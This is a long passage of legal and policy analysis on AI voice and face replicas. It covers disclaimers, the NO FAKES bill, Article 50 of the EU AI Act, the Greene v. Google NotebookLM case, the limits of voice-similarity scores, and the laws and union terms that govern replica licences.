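| Use of a performance | Nothing, since the bear still dances the same routine |
| Loss of commercial value | Customers may stop assuming an endorsement, but the advertiser still hasn't paid |
| Loss of control | Nothing, if the wrong is the lack of permission |
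| Indignity | It may help against a false confession, but hardly against a sexual image |
| Deception | It removes the harm if people notice the label and believe it |
| Loss of paid work | Nothing, unless customers prefer human performers |

The notice also has to contain the right information. Customers who read "Made with AI" learn how the perfume company produced its picture of the film star, but not whether her family agreed. Because many people license their replicas, customers could still assume that she or her family had endorsed the perfume. To prevent that, the company would have to state that neither had endorsed it.

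If a man's clip of the neighbour reading the weather carries a label saying it is fake, he isn't attributing a performance to her, so the fourth step of the argument, which was about performances that others attribute to someone, doesn't cover it. Kirkpatrick thinks that no label can make an unauthorised deepfake acceptable. He grants that a watermark may stop viewers from being fooled, but argues that forging a signature is still wrong if the bank spots the forgery. That forger, however, wants the bank to believe that the account holder signed. A labelled clip is more like a cheque with "specimen, not signed by the account holder" printed across it, which would hardly be a forgery.

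Kirkpatrick could reply that the man still used her face as raw material. But then the argument depends on the fifth step alone, and it is less obvious why that use is a serious wrong if nobody thinks she did anything. The reply is much more convincing for sexual images, where the victim may object mainly to what the maker did with her body, whatever the caption says.

### Two opposite rules on disclaimers

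The NO FAKES bill comes close to the control theory. Under the text that the U.S. Senate printed in June, each person has a right to authorise digital replicas of herself. Labelling a replica as unauthorised or AI-made is no defence, and she doesn't have to prove any loss. An individual who violates the right owes her at least $5,000 for each work, and a company that isn't an online service owes at least $25,000. New York made a similar choice in 2025 when it removed the disclaimer defence from its law on dead performers.

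The bill doesn't go as far as Kirkpatrick's position. It covers only replicas that someone makes available to the public, so the man in Öhman's case wouldn't be liable. A label can also matter indirectly, because the bill exempts documentary and biographical portrayals of a person as herself unless they create a false impression that the work is an authentic recording in which she took part. A caption reading "AI reconstruction" would be good evidence that a documentary doesn't create that impression. The same caption wouldn't help someone who releases an ordinary pop song in a singer's cloned voice.

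The duties in Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act are intended to reduce the risk of deception and manipulation, according to Massa, Grech and Scicluna, lawyers who have summarised the Act. The article requires organisations that use AI to make or alter a "deep fake" to disclose that the content is artificial. The definition of a deep fake fits the aim of preventing deception because it covers images, audio and video that resemble existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard advises that routine touch-ups are exempt, but that altering a product to look better than it is probably isn't. A law based on personal rights would not cover such an alteration, because it imitates nobody.

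This disclosure duty has applied since 2 August 2026, and national authorities can now enforce it, as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains. Article 50 also requires developers to mark AI output in a machine-readable form. McCann FitzGerald's *One Month to Go* (2026) describes a late amendment that gave developers until 2 December 2026 to do this for systems already on the market. That grace period has just ended. According to Addleshaw Goddard, fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, with lower limits for smaller companies.

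The Act sets a lighter disclosure duty for evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works. Their makers must still disclose the deep fake, but in a way that doesn't spoil the work. The European Commission issued guidelines on 20 July, and Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026) describes the duties and the icons the Commission has proposed as labels. Net Influencer's *The EU AI Act and the Creator Economy* reports that the European Advertising Standards Alliance welcomed the lighter treatment of some creative advertisements but complained that the guidelines stretch "deep fake" beyond the Act's wording.

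The two approaches can give opposite results. The singer who licensed her voice for birthday messages has given her permission, so the NO FAKES bill would not make the company liable, but Article 50 would require it to tell her fans that the messages are synthetic. If a company sold a navigation app with an unknown actor's cloned voice, clearly labelled but used without his permission, it would meet its Article 50 duty to disclose but owe him at least $25,000 under the NO FAKES bill.

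European law also addresses control, but outside Article 50. That article gives the actor no veto and no share of any fine, though he may have a claim under data protection law or national personality rights, like the dubbing actor who won in Berlin. Because the Union put the duty to the audience in one law and left the person's own rights to others, neither has to serve both purposes. However, the law made specially for AI gives an ordinary person little help. Article 50 doesn't even require a label from a private individual who clones his neighbour's voice for purely personal purposes.

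### Do people think a label makes imitation acceptable?

In *Deepfake Privacy* (2021), Kugler and Pace tested this question in three studies. In the main one, a representative sample of American adults judged deepfake videos made without the subject's consent. Some of the videos were pornographic, and some were labelled as fictional. People thought the non-pornographic videos were substantially less wrong if they were labelled, or if they showed the person doing something harmless rather than, for instance, taking illegal drugs. Labelling the pornographic videos did not make them seem less wrong.

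Dignity probably explains these answers best. A label makes it less humiliating to appear in a video about drugs, but does little for someone in a sexual one. Deception alone doesn't explain the answers, since a label should then have helped with pornography too. Control alone doesn't either, because the label often mattered even though none of the people in the videos had given permission. Still, these were opinions about videos from 2021, and people may feel differently about a cloned voice that competes with its owner for work.

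More recent research also gives reason to doubt that labels reliably prevent deception. In three experiments for *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings* (2026), Clark and Lewandowsky showed participants a deepfake of a person confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing, and warned some of them that it was fake. Participants who believed the warning were often still influenced by the video when judging the person's guilt. A label can also disappear when someone reposts a clip from a longer video. Disclosure therefore offers little protection to a teacher whose pupils circulate a fake confession, even if the first pupil labelled it.

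A drafter could make the effect of a label depend on the use. A label should not be a defence for a sexual replica or a fabricated confession, which does harm even when labelled. Nor should it excuse a business that uses someone's voice to serve customers without consent, since requiring consent there would restrict public debate very little. The dental practice would then have to switch off the receptionist's clone, even if it told every caller that the voice was synthetic. But the man who posted his neighbour's weather forecast could reasonably use his label as a defence, as long as it stayed on the clip.

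## When a voice or face counts as someone's

The case for making the dental practice switch off its clone depends on the voice on the telephone line being the receptionist's. The practice might deny this and say it bought a stock voice from a software company or hired another woman to record the messages. A law therefore has to define when a voice or face counts as a particular person's.

People who argue about whether a voice or face counts as someone's often confuse resemblance, recognition, copying and intention. Resemblance is how alike two voices or faces are when someone compares them closely. Recognition is whether people who know a person would think they were hearing or seeing that person. Copying means that the maker put recordings or pictures of the person into the system, and intention means that the maker was trying to imitate the person.

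People can easily recognise a voice as someone's when it doesn't measure as similar, or fail to recognise one that does. An impressionist who exaggerates a politician's drawl may produce a voice that measures quite unlike the politician's, yet everyone recognises it. A stranger in another country may sound exactly like a particular receptionist without anyone ever noticing.

| Voice | Resemblance | Recognition | Copying | Intention |
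|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bette Midler's backing singer in the Ford commercial | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Lovo's clone of Paul Lehrman, by his account | Yes | Yes, by colleagues | Yes | Yes |
| Sky, by OpenAI's account | Yes | Yes, by many listeners | No | No |
| A general-purpose voice that a company trained on thousands of narrators | No | No | Yes | No |
| A pupil's failed attempt to clone his teacher | No | No | Yes | Yes |

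The narrators in the fourth row object to the use of their voices as data, not to imitation. Book narrators and others have sued Google and Meta, alleging that the companies used their voices to develop AI systems. In August, both companies were asking federal judges to dismiss the suits, according to MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026).

Anyone can compare two recordings, and a claimant's friends and clients can say whom they recognise, but proof of copying or intention is usually in the maker's files.

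### The definition in the NO FAKES bill

The test in the NO FAKES bill is mainly whether people can recognize the person. Under the text that the U.S. Senate printed in June, a digital replica must be "newly created", "computer-generated" and "highly realistic", and it must also be "readily identifiable" as an individual's voice or visual likeness. The definition covers recordings and pictures in which the person did not perform or appear, and those in which she did but someone materially altered the fundamental character of her performance or appearance.

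"Newly created" excludes a reposted old recording, and a separate clause excludes samples, remixes and remastered versions authorised by the copyright holder. "Computer-generated" excludes Midler's backing singer. "Highly realistic" must exclude cartoons and robotic voices, but the bill doesn't specify whether a voice has to be realistic as a human voice or as this person's voice. The first reading makes more sense, because the next few words already deal with the link to a particular person.

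Most disputes will therefore be about whether a person is "readily identifiable". The bill doesn't say who has to be able to identify the person, and neither does New York's law on dead performers, which uses the same phrase. The receptionist's patients and colleagues would recognise her clone, but the general public wouldn't.

Context can also make it hard to decide whether a voice counts as someone's. Suppose a blogger puts a bland synthetic voice under a senator's photograph, with his name in the caption. Everyone knows whom the blogger means, but only from the photograph and caption. The bill requires that the representation be identifiable *as the voice* of the individual, which suggests that people must be able to identify him from the sound itself. Real cases will be less clear, because a hint changes whose voice people think they hear. For example, some of those who heard Johansson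 in Sky had already read Altman's one-word post about her film.

Listeners may also disagree. If a third of them think of one presenter, a third think of another and the rest think of nobody, the voice is arguably not "readily" identifiable as anyone's. A drafter could settle this by requiring that a substantial share of the people who know the claimant's voice would mistake the imitation for it. This would still be a standard rather than a rule, but courts would know which listeners to consider.

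The definition doesn't mention copying or intention, so it can cover a voice whose maker never used the claimant's recordings. This helps claimants who can't find out how someone made a clone. The definition can also cover a voice that sounds like somebody by accident.

### The defence for coincidence

The bill the senators introduced in May had no defence for accidental resemblance, but the Judiciary Committee's version has one. Someone who publishes a replica is not liable if its resemblance to the actual person is "purely coincidental" and that person either has not achieved public recognition or has a voice or likeness without commercial value.

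Suppose a furniture shop uses an image generator to make a smiling man for its website, and the man happens to look just like a schoolteacher in Ohio. The shop has a defence, because the teacher is not publicly known. It would also have a defence against Linnea Sage, one of the two voice actors who sued Lovo, because the public doesn't know her. Her voice has commercial value, but the shop needs to meet only one of the two conditions. If the man looks like a film star, the shop has no defence under this clause, even if it can prove that nobody there had seen the star's films.

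The shop can't rely on a notice that any resemblance to real people is accidental, because the bill doesn't count such a notice as evidence. The defence also doesn't cover people who distribute tools for making replicas, presumably because a tool designed to imitate a specific person can hardly do so by coincidence.

The word "purely" may be hard to apply. A casting director who has never thought of a particular radio presenter might notice in the last round of auditions that the best candidate sounds like him, and hire the candidate anyway. The resemblance began as a coincidence, but the director knew about it when she hired the candidate. A court could reasonably decide either way.

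#### The performer who sounds like a star

The bill doesn't stop an actress who naturally sounds like a film star from narrating audiobooks in person, because her own speech is not computer-generated. She runs into difficulty if she licenses a synthetic version of her voice, which is a growing part of the work available to voice actors.

The bill gives each individual the right to authorise a replica "embodying" her own voice, so the company that hires the actress will say that it has her permission. The star will say that the voice is readily identifiable as hers and that she gave no permission. The bill has no rule for deciding between these claims. The star probably has the better argument. The committee would have had little reason to include a defence for coincidental resemblance unless such a resemblance could otherwise break the law, and it withheld that defence where the person is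 famous and her voice is valuable.

A separate knowledge requirement would protect a company that honestly hadn't noticed the resemblance, but perhaps only until the star's lawyers pointed it out. The company's safest choice would then be to drop the actress. She would be in much the same position as the newcomer in Judge Oetken's hypothetical, whom he did not want trademark law to restrict.

Under the bill, a star can stop an unknown actress from licensing a voice that happens to sound like the star's. But if the star licenses her voice first, the actress can't stop anyone, because she is not publicly known. The bill's drafters have explicitly made fame matter, so they should justify it. The best reason is that a company can check a new voice against those of a few thousand famous people, as OpenAI suggested in its "no-go voice list", but can't check it against everybody's. That is a good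 reason to excuse companies that accidentally imitate unknown people, but a poor reason to let a star prevent another woman from selling her own voice.

A better clause would provide that a voice made with the consent of the person who naturally speaks that way is not a replica of anyone else, unless the maker selected, altered or promoted it to suggest someone else. The exception would cover a company that holds auditions until it finds a double. But the exception would depend on the maker's intention in the cases where intention is hardest to prove, so it would work only if courts were willing to order companies to hand over casting briefs and internal messages.

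### David Greene and NotebookLM

*Greene v. Google* is the closest thing to a court case about Sky. David Greene hosted *Morning Edition*, a news programme on the American public radio network NPR, for nearly a decade. In September 2024 Google added a feature to its research tool NotebookLM that turns a user's documents into a podcast with a male and a female AI host. Friends wrote to ask Greene whether he had licensed his voice. He told the *Washington Post*, which TheWrap quotes, that hearing the male host was an "eerie moment where you feel like you're listening to yourself".

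Greene sued in a California state court on 23 January 2026, under the state's statutory and judge-made rights of publicity and its laws on unfair competition and unjust enrichment. In his complaint, *David L. Greene v. Google LLC, and Alphabet Inc* (2026), he alleges that Google trained its system on his broadcasts. He also alleges that, "regardless of the precise technical means used", the company deliberately made the male host sound so much like him that ordinary listeners believed it was him.

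Greene has fairly good public evidence that listeners recognized him. A reviewer for the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, wrote in 2024, long before any lawsuit, that one of the voices sounded "eerily like" Greene. But the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that users had also suggested the voices sounded like the technology podcaster Leo Laporte and Dax Shepard and Monica Padman's comedy podcast, *Armchair Expert*.

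Greene then infers both copying and intention from the resemblance. He argues that his voice could not be in the product unless it had been in the training data, and that, given his distinguished career, the likeness can't be accidental. Particle.news' *David Greene Sues Google, Alleging NotebookLM Cloned His Voice* reports that Google spokesman José Castañeda said the company based the male voice on a professional actor whom it paid. If that is true, the actor's natural voice could explain the resemblance without any copying. It wouldn't rule out intention, since Google could have chosen the actor because he sounded like a public radio host, or like Greene in particular.

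Greene also offers recordings of his podcast beside NotebookLM's summaries of the same episodes. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the recordings share a subject, and probably some phrases, which would make any two male presenters seem more alike.

#### Outputs and inputs

Google (2026) moved the case to federal court in March, arguing that Greene was really complaining about the copying of his recordings, which is a matter for federal copyright law. If the court had agreed, his state claims would probably have failed, because copyright law displaces state claims that cover the same ground and does not forbid imitating a voice.

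Judge Charles Breyer rejected the argument on 23 July, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Remand* (2026), and sent the case back to the state court. He reasoned that Greene's claims concern what NotebookLM puts out, a voice like Greene's, rather than what Google put in, and that any copying was only a means of producing that voice. He distinguished an earlier case in which the singer Debra Laws objected to the use of a sample from one of her songs. Her whole complaint was about a particular recorded performance, which is the kind of thing copyright covers, whereas no recording contains all of a person's voice.

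Google also argued that *Midler* didn't apply because a human did the imitating in that case. Breyer replied that *Midler* concerned the imitation of voices generally, and that Greene's claims were "just like those in Midler, but with AI rather than a voice actor". He was deciding which court should hear the case. He didn't decide whether Google had imitated Greene, or address the company's argument that Greene had no valid claim even under state law.

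*Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court* (Coats, 2026) reports that a California state judge has since overruled Google's demurrer, a request to throw out a case because the facts alleged, even if true, would not break the law. The case can proceed, but Greene still has to prove his facts.

The facts Greene needs may depend on which claim he brings. Under *Midler*, California's statute covers only the claimant's own voice, so his statutory claim is strong if Google built the host from his broadcasts and very weak if it used an actor. The judge-made right also covers sound-alikes, but only if the imitation is deliberate and the voice is widely known. If Google hired an actor and nobody there had Greene in mind, he should lose on both claims, even if many of his friends thought the voice was his.

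### What a similarity score measures

Greene hired a forensic software company to compare his voice with the AI host's. It reported a "confidence rating" of 53–60%, on a scale from −100% to 100%, that Google had used his voice in training. The company treats anything above 50% as relatively strong evidence that two samples come from the same speaker. It found little or no similarity between the AI host and other NPR presenters.

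Software of this kind usually turns each recording into a list of a few hundred numbers. Its developers train it on recordings of thousands of people, adjusting it until two recordings of the same person produce similar lists and recordings of different people produce dissimilar ones. The program then compares two lists, *a* and *b*, with a formula called cosine similarity:

*s* = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

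The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of the matching numbers. The bottom is the product of the lists' lengths when each list is treated as an arrow. For example, the two-number lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) give (12 + 12) / (5 × 5), or 0.96, because the arrows point in nearly the same direction. The lists (3, 4) and (4, −3) give 0 because the arrows are at right angles. The score ranges from −1 to 1.

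Greene's complaint uses the term "cosine similarity", which fits the company's scale, so his figure is very probably a score of 0.53 to 0.60. Such a score is not a 53–60% chance that Google used his recordings, although the complaint's wording makes it easy to read it that way. Converting the score to a probability requires knowing how often the program gives such a score to two recordings of the same person, and how often to recordings of two different people. Even then, the result would concern how alike the voices are. A paid actor who happened to sound like Greene could produce the same score, so it can't show what was in the training data.

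#### Sky among 600 actresses

The best-known test of Sky has similar limits. For NPR's *Voice analysis shows striking similarity between Scarlett Johansson and ChatGPT* (2024), researchers at Arizona State University used several AI models to compare Sky with the voices of about 600 professional actresses. Johansson's voice was more similar to Sky than 98% of the other actresses' voices were. But the models often rated Anne Hathaway's and Keri Russell's voices as even more similar.

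The researchers estimated that Sky and Johansson would have vocal tracts of the same length. But Sky's voice was slightly higher in pitch and less breathy than Johansson's, and far more expressive than hers is in ordinary speech. Visar Berisha, who led the work, concluded that the voices were "similar but likely not identical".

IT Brew's *Synthetic media expert finds no voice match between Scarlett Johansson’s real voice* (2024) reports that another expert found no match between Sky and Johansson's real voice. Both this result and the Arizona result can be correct, because Johansson's voice could easily be very close to Sky's without matching it. The expert tested whether the voices matched, while the Arizona researchers measured how close Johansson's voice came compared with other women's.

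The 98% figure is also less striking than it sounds. It means that about 12 of the 600 actresses in the sample were at least as close to Sky as Johansson was. If the same proportion held for women in general, 20,000 in every million would be that close. Johansson, Hathaway and Russell could not plausibly all have claims to the same voice. The obvious reason to single out Johansson is that Altman had asked her and not the others, which is evidence about intention but not about how similar the voices are.

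#### Why thresholds produce false matches

A court or platform using such software would have to choose a score above which two voices count as a match. Suppose a fraudster has cloned the voice of one man among a million, and an investigator compares the clone with all of their voices. The figures are invented, but the pattern is general.

| Threshold | Chance of finding the real source | False matches per comparison | False matches among a million men |
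|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 1 in 100 | About 10,000 |
| Medium | 95% | 1 in 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| High | 70% | 1 in 100,000 | About 10 |

At the medium threshold, the program wrongly flags about one innocent man in every 1,000. That puts about 1,000 strangers on its list, very likely alongside the one real source. With no other evidence, any particular man on the list has about a one in 1,000 chance of being the source. Raising the threshold shortens the list, but the program then misses 30% of real clones.

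The same program is much more useful when other evidence has already narrowed the field. If the investigator knows that the fraudster had recordings of only 20 men, and considers each equally likely at first, a match at the medium threshold makes it 98% likely that she has found the right one:

(0.95 × 1/20) / (0.95 × 1/20 + 0.001 × 19/20) ≈ 0.98

Greene comes from a far larger pool than 20 suspects, because millions of people have heard the NotebookLM host, and any of them who knew a man with a similar voice might have written to him. The men who receive such messages are bound to include some who sound very like the host by chance, and software will tend to give those men high scores too. Greene's score therefore adds less to his friends' impressions than it seems to. The low scores of other NPR presenters show that the host doesn't merely have a typical NPR voice, but nobody had picked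 those presenters for sounding like the host. Testing Laporte and Shepard, whom other listeners named, would be more informative. The best comparison would be with the unprocessed recordings of Google's actor, if the company has to produce them.

When software matches a voice to someone it wasn't copied from, the match is a mistake only if the legal test is copying. If the test is whether people would recognise that person, a stranger with the same voice is a correct match, and better software won't change that.

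### What listeners can tell

The NO FAKES definition depends on realism and recognition, so experiments with listeners are more directly relevant to it than acoustic scores. Barrington, Cooper and Farid report several such experiments in *People Are Poorly Equipped to Detect AI-Powered Voice Clones* (2025). Participants who heard a real voice and its AI clone judged them to be the same person about 80% of the time. When asked whether a voice was AI-generated, participants correctly identified the AI voices only about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

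Later that year Nadine Lavan and colleagues published a similar result in *Voice Clones Sound Realistic but Not (Yet) Hyperrealistic*. Their listeners judged clones to be human 58% of the time and real voices to be human 62% of the time. Both studies used software from 2025 or earlier, and cloning has improved since. Almost any competent clone is therefore now "highly realistic", so whether it counts as someone's voice will depend almost entirely on whether it is "readily identifiable".

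The 80% figure is harder to apply because the participants compared two voices side by side, whereas an audiobook listener recognises a narrator from memory. People generally recognise voices they know well much better than voices they have only just heard, so a voice actor's regular clients may do better than the participants. But the clients may also be too ready to hear someone they know, particularly if a lawyer has just mentioned the actor's name.

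The trial judge in Tom Waits's case against the makers of Doritos gave the jury a sensible version of the test. People familiar with Waits's voice had to have believed that he was performing. It was not enough that they were reminded of him or thought the singer sounded like him. This test would protect an unknown narrator whose clients are fooled by an imitation, but would not cover a voice that merely reminds people of a star. A listener who reads "AI-generated" won't believe that anyone is performing, so for labelled clones the test should be whose voice the listener thinks it is.

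A fair test would be to play the voice to people who know the claimant, without naming him, and ask whether they recognise anyone. Suppose 55 of 100 regular clients name the actor. Another 100 hear a different synthetic voice of the same sex, age and accent, and ten of them also name him. About ten of the first 100 would therefore have guessed him anyway, which leaves about 45 who recognised something particular to the disputed voice. Courts already accept surveys with such controls in trademark cases. The receptionist could not afford a survey, but evidence from three or four patients who rang the practice and greeted her by name would show much the same thing.

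### Style without a voice

Some of Greene's evidence is about how he speaks rather than the sound of his voice. He complains that the AI host has his cadence and mannerisms, and he has pointed to particular verbal tics. To support his case, he also quotes a review that says the AI podcast has "the flow and cadence of your typical NPR explainer", but this suggests that Google may have imitated a kind of programme rather than Greene himself.

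Software can separate a person's voice from their style of speaking. An engineer could record an actor who has learned all of Greene's pauses and hesitations, then convert the recording into a stranger's voice, keeping only Greene's style. She could also clone Greene's voice and have it read a tax form in a monotone, with none of his style. A law on digital replicas should clearly cover the monotone clone, but lawmakers should be much more reluctant to cover the stranger's voice with Greene's pauses.

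The main reason is that people acquire their styles from each other. According to the Inquirer, Greene idolised the Pittsburgh Pirates' baseball commentator, Lanny Frattare, as a boy and used to sit at games pretending to be the announcer. At NPR he learned techniques from the political correspondent Don Gonyea. If a way of talking belonged to whoever became famous for it, Greene might have needed permission to start his career. Protecting the timbre of a voice wouldn't create this problem, because timbre depends largely on the speaker's body.

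American law has mostly kept to this line. The jury in Waits's case could not hold the companies liable for imitating his singing style alone, and the Copyright Office declined to recommend protecting artistic style. The NO FAKES bill covers only a voice or visual likeness. The decision in favour of Vanna White is the exception, because the robot had neither her face nor her voice.

The singer and songwriter Jason Isbell and several other musicians have brought a proposed class action against Suno, whose software generates songs. They accuse it of extracting and exploiting musicians' identifying attributes, according to Law360's *Jason Isbell Says Suno Exploits Identities Like 'The Borg'*. Isbell's complaint resembles Midler's if users can generate songs in his recognisable voice. But if the voice isn't recognisably anyone's and the songs only share his style of melody and storytelling, a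 ruling for him would also give him a claim against human songwriters influenced by his records.

A right over one's identity is the wrong way to deal with imitation of style, even though AI can imitate style on a far larger scale than people can. A young songwriter needs years to absorb Isbell's style and adds something of her own along the way, while a program can produce a thousand songs in it overnight. Those songs could cost him income even though no listener mistakes the singer for him. That harm is real, but audiobook narrators suffer the same kind from a synthetic voice that resembles nobody. Rules on training data or payment would address this kind of loss more directly.

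Mannerisms can still matter as evidence. A voice that is only fairly close to Greene's may become readily identifiable as his once it also has his hesitations and his way of greeting a guest. A drafter could let courts consider delivery together with the sound of the voice, while stating that delivery alone is never enough. Even under that rule, Greene could sue over the use of his name if the AI host opened its programme with "I'm David Greene", whatever the host sounded like.

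## Who holds the right and what counts as consent

A person may have no claim over a clone of their voice, even when everyone agrees whose voice it is. Some laws protect only people with a well-known or valuable identity, and almost all of them let people give permission in a contract, which people may sign without understanding.

### Fame as a condition

The NO FAKES bill gives the right to every "individual", defined in the text that the U.S. Senate printed in June as a human being, living or dead. Tennessee's ELVIS Act also covers everyone. It forbids knowingly publishing anyone's voice or likeness without authorisation, even outside advertising, according to Morrison Foerster's *Digital Avatars Deep Dive Series* (2025). California's main statute for living people doesn't require fame either, but it applies only to products and advertising, according to the California Assembly Committee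 on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1111 (Ashby)* (2026). The state's judge-made rule on soundalikes, from Bette Midler's case, protects only widely known voices.

Suppose a stranger clones a retired bus driver's voice for a video in which the driver seems to insult his neighbours, and the stranger makes no money from it. Suppose also that a publisher clones a little-known narrator's voice from her old recordings and sells audiobooks read in the cloned voice. Leaving aside exceptions for free speech, the driver and the narrator would fare as follows.

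| Law | Bus driver | Narrator |
|---|---|---|
| *Midler* rule | No claim | Probably no claim |
| California's statute | No claim | Probably a claim |
| ELVIS Act | A claim | A claim |
| NO FAKES bill | A claim | A claim |

Dropping the fame test from the *Midler* rule would help the narrator but not the bus driver, because nobody used the driver's voice to sell anything. Companies rarely have a reason to advertise with a private citizen's voice, so a law limited to commercial uses mostly protects famous people even if it doesn't mention fame.

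Another weakness in California's statute affects employees. If an employer's advertisement shows an employee only incidentally, courts presume that the employer didn't knowingly use her likeness without consent, unless she produces evidence that it did. This presumption dates from 1971 and covers photographs and likenesses, not voices. In 2026 the state senate voted 36–0 for SB 1111, which would remove the presumption and confirm that the statute covers digital replicas.

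A fame test makes sense if the law is only meant to protect income, but the bus driver isn't complaining about income. The test is hardly needed for the narrator either, because a publisher that clones her voice and sells the result has shown that the voice is worth something.

### Selling a voice and licensing it

In 1953 the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, decided a dispute between two chewing gum companies over baseball cards. One had paid players for the exclusive use of their photographs, and its rival had signed some of the same players. The rival argued that the players had only waived their privacy, a personal right that a company cannot own. The court held that the players also had a "right of publicity", which they could grant exclusively. According to Moldawer (2025), this decision is the source of the idea that publicity, unlike privacy, is property that people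 can transfer and that can outlast them.

An assignment sells the right outright, while a licence only permits certain uses. A singer who had assigned the right to her voice would need the buyer's permission to make a replica of herself. The Assembly committee quotes Jennifer Rothman, who wrote in 2018 that aspiring musicians, actors and models routinely sign blanket assignments and licences, some of them perpetual, to get a role or a record deal. She argues in The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Who Will Own Your Digital Twin?* that letting a company own someone's identity for ever violates that person's constitutional right to liberty.

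The NO FAKES bill bans assignment during a person's life and limits licences:

- Creditors can't take the right from a living person through bankruptcy or a court order. The committee added this in June.
- An adult's licence can last at most ten years. She must sign it herself, and it must contain "a reasonably specific description of the intended uses".
- A child's licence can last at most five years and ends when the child turns 18. It needs the same description and a court's approval.
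- The limits on licences don't apply if a collective bargaining agreement that addresses digital replicas governs the licence.
- When a licence ends, the company may keep using recordings and films that already contain the replica, within the terms of the licence.

A company would not be liable under the bill for anything covered by a licence or contract signed before the bill became law. For example, a model who signed away her likeness for ever in 2020 would not benefit from the ten-year limit.

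The bill also lets some companies sue over replicas of their artists. A record label qualifies if it has an exclusive contract for a singer's services or an exclusive licence to distribute her recordings. This helps a singer who can't afford a lawyer, but her label could also sue a fan over an imitation she enjoys, unless she has authorised it. The power may extend beyond music, because the bill's definition of a "sound recording artist" includes anyone who performs in sound recordings for a living. A publisher with exclusive rights to one audiobook could argue that it may sue over a clone of the narrator.

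### Rothman's objection to broad licences

Rothman (2025), in *Revised No FAKES Act Still Poses Danger of Our Losing Control*, approves of the ban on assignment but argues that a broad licence can have much the same effect. She doubts that courts will apply the requirement of a "reasonably specific" description strictly. If a judge accepted "in audio-visual works" as a description, a woman who had agreed to it could find her replica in a pornographic scene. The licence would count as her authorisation, so she might be unable to have the scene removed under the TAKE IT DOWN Act.

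Rothman also thinks the ten-year limit is weaker than it looks, because companies can keep using replicas made before a licence ends. An audiobook company whose licence to a narrator's voice ends in a month could generate readings of 5,000 books before then and, if the licence covered audiobooks in general, go on selling them for decades. The narrator would be competing with a replica of her own voice long after her permission had run out. A drafter could prevent this by allowing continued use only of works that the public could already buy or watch when the licence ended.

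Rothman also objected that an "authorized representative", such as a manager, could license someone's replica without telling them. The June version now requires adults to sign for themselves, though a representative can still sign for a child. She has since described the revised bill as "mostly improved".

The bill's supporters reply that its limits on licences protect the individual "from bad deals", as Hughes puts it in *NO FAKES Act*, a law professor's sympathetic account of the 2024 version. Voice actors also need to be able to license their voices if they are to earn anything from synthetic speech. A ten-year licence with a written description is a clear improvement on a perpetual assignment, and Rothman's own evidence suggests that perpetual assignments are common.

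That reply is less convincing for people who don't license their voices for a living. American law generally accepts electronic signatures, so a company might obtain a valid licence from someone who signs an app's terms without reading them. Rothman proposes in The Regulatory Review's *Reintroduced No FAKES Act Still Needs Revision* (2025) that a licence describe each use separately or, where that isn't possible, let the person review and approve later uses. She also suggests requiring each person to have a lawyer. Some state legislators have proposed this too, according to MultiState's *Digital Replica Legislation in 2026 Expands Right of Publicity* (2026).

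Asking people to approve each new kind of use is better than requiring a lawyer for every licence. A message asking "May we also use your voice in a political advertisement?" costs almost nothing, while a lawyer could easily have charged more to read a contract than the $400 Linnea Sage, one of the voice actors who sued Lovo, earned for her recordings. If lawyers were required, clients would probably stop offering small jobs or would supply a lawyer of their own choosing.

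### Contract laws in California and New York

California and New York passed laws on replica contracts in 2024. California's AB 2602, now section 927 of the California Labor Code, makes a clause unenforceable against a worker or performer if three things are true:

1. The clause allows a replica to do work that she would otherwise have done in person.
2. It has no reasonably specific description of the intended uses.
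3. She had neither a lawyer who negotiated the replica rights, with the commercial terms set out clearly in a document she signed, nor a union whose collective agreement expressly addresses replicas.

The law firm Perkins Coie points out that a court can reject the clause only if all three conditions hold. The Assembly committee's summary joins the last two with "or", which makes the law sound much more protective than it is. A clause can bind a performer who had no lawyer if it is specific, or one who had a good lawyer even if it is vague.

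A vague clause is also enforceable if the uses are consistent with the rest of the contract and with the fundamental character of what the performer recorded. This probably allows a studio to correct a misread line, but not to put an actor into a new scene.

The law covers contracts for "personal or professional services", so it isn't limited to entertainers. If the dental receptionist's employment contract had allowed the practice to use her voice "in any form", she could argue that the clause is unenforceable because the clone answers calls she would otherwise have answered, the clause describes no particular use, and she had no lawyer. The practice would reply that answering the telephone is not a "performance", a word the statute also uses.

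New York's law, printed in the New York State Senate's *Contracts for the creation and use of digital replicas* (2025), has nearly the same conditions, but the one about lawyers is garbled. Read literally, it applies only where the performer had no lawyer *and* the contract did not state the licensing terms clearly in a part that she signed separately. A studio could therefore argue that a clear, separately signed page is enough, even if she had no lawyer. In California, she would also need to have had a lawyer. New York's legislators very probably meant to require both, but performers shouldn't have to go to court to establish that.

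The two contract laws stop a company from relying on the clause but provide no damages, so the performer has to find another law under which to sue. California's law also leaves exclusivity terms in force. A studio might therefore lose the right to use an actor's replica while the actor remains bound by a promise not to license it to anyone else.

### What union agreements add

The film and television contract that ended the 2023 Hollywood actors' strike requires a producer to get a performer's clear consent to a replica, with a reasonably specific description of its intended use. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) describes the California and New York laws as extending these ideas to all types of performance.

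The union also won pay for the use of replicas, which neither state requires. When a producer makes a replica with an actor's participation and uses it for new scenes in the same production, the producer generally has to pay him for the days he would have needed to perform the scenes himself. This removes much of the reason to replace him. A law that requires only consent lets a producer offer a beginner nothing extra for her replica and hire someone else if she refuses.

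Rothman notes that union agreements may not protect non-members, members who signed a bad contract before joining, or members who work for companies that haven't accepted the union's terms. The NO FAKES exemption is based on the assumption that a union will negotiate terms at least as good as the bill's, but it applies to any collective agreement that "addresses" replicas. Under the bill, a weak union could accept thirty-year licences that don't describe the uses. A drafter could easily fix this by requiring exempt agreements to meet a minimum standard.

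### One broad clause under each set of rules

An actress with no agent, lawyer or union spends two days filming a small part in a television series. Her contract allows the studio to "create and use digital replicas of the performer in any medium, for any purpose, for ever". The studio brings her character back in the next season using a replica instead of hiring her.

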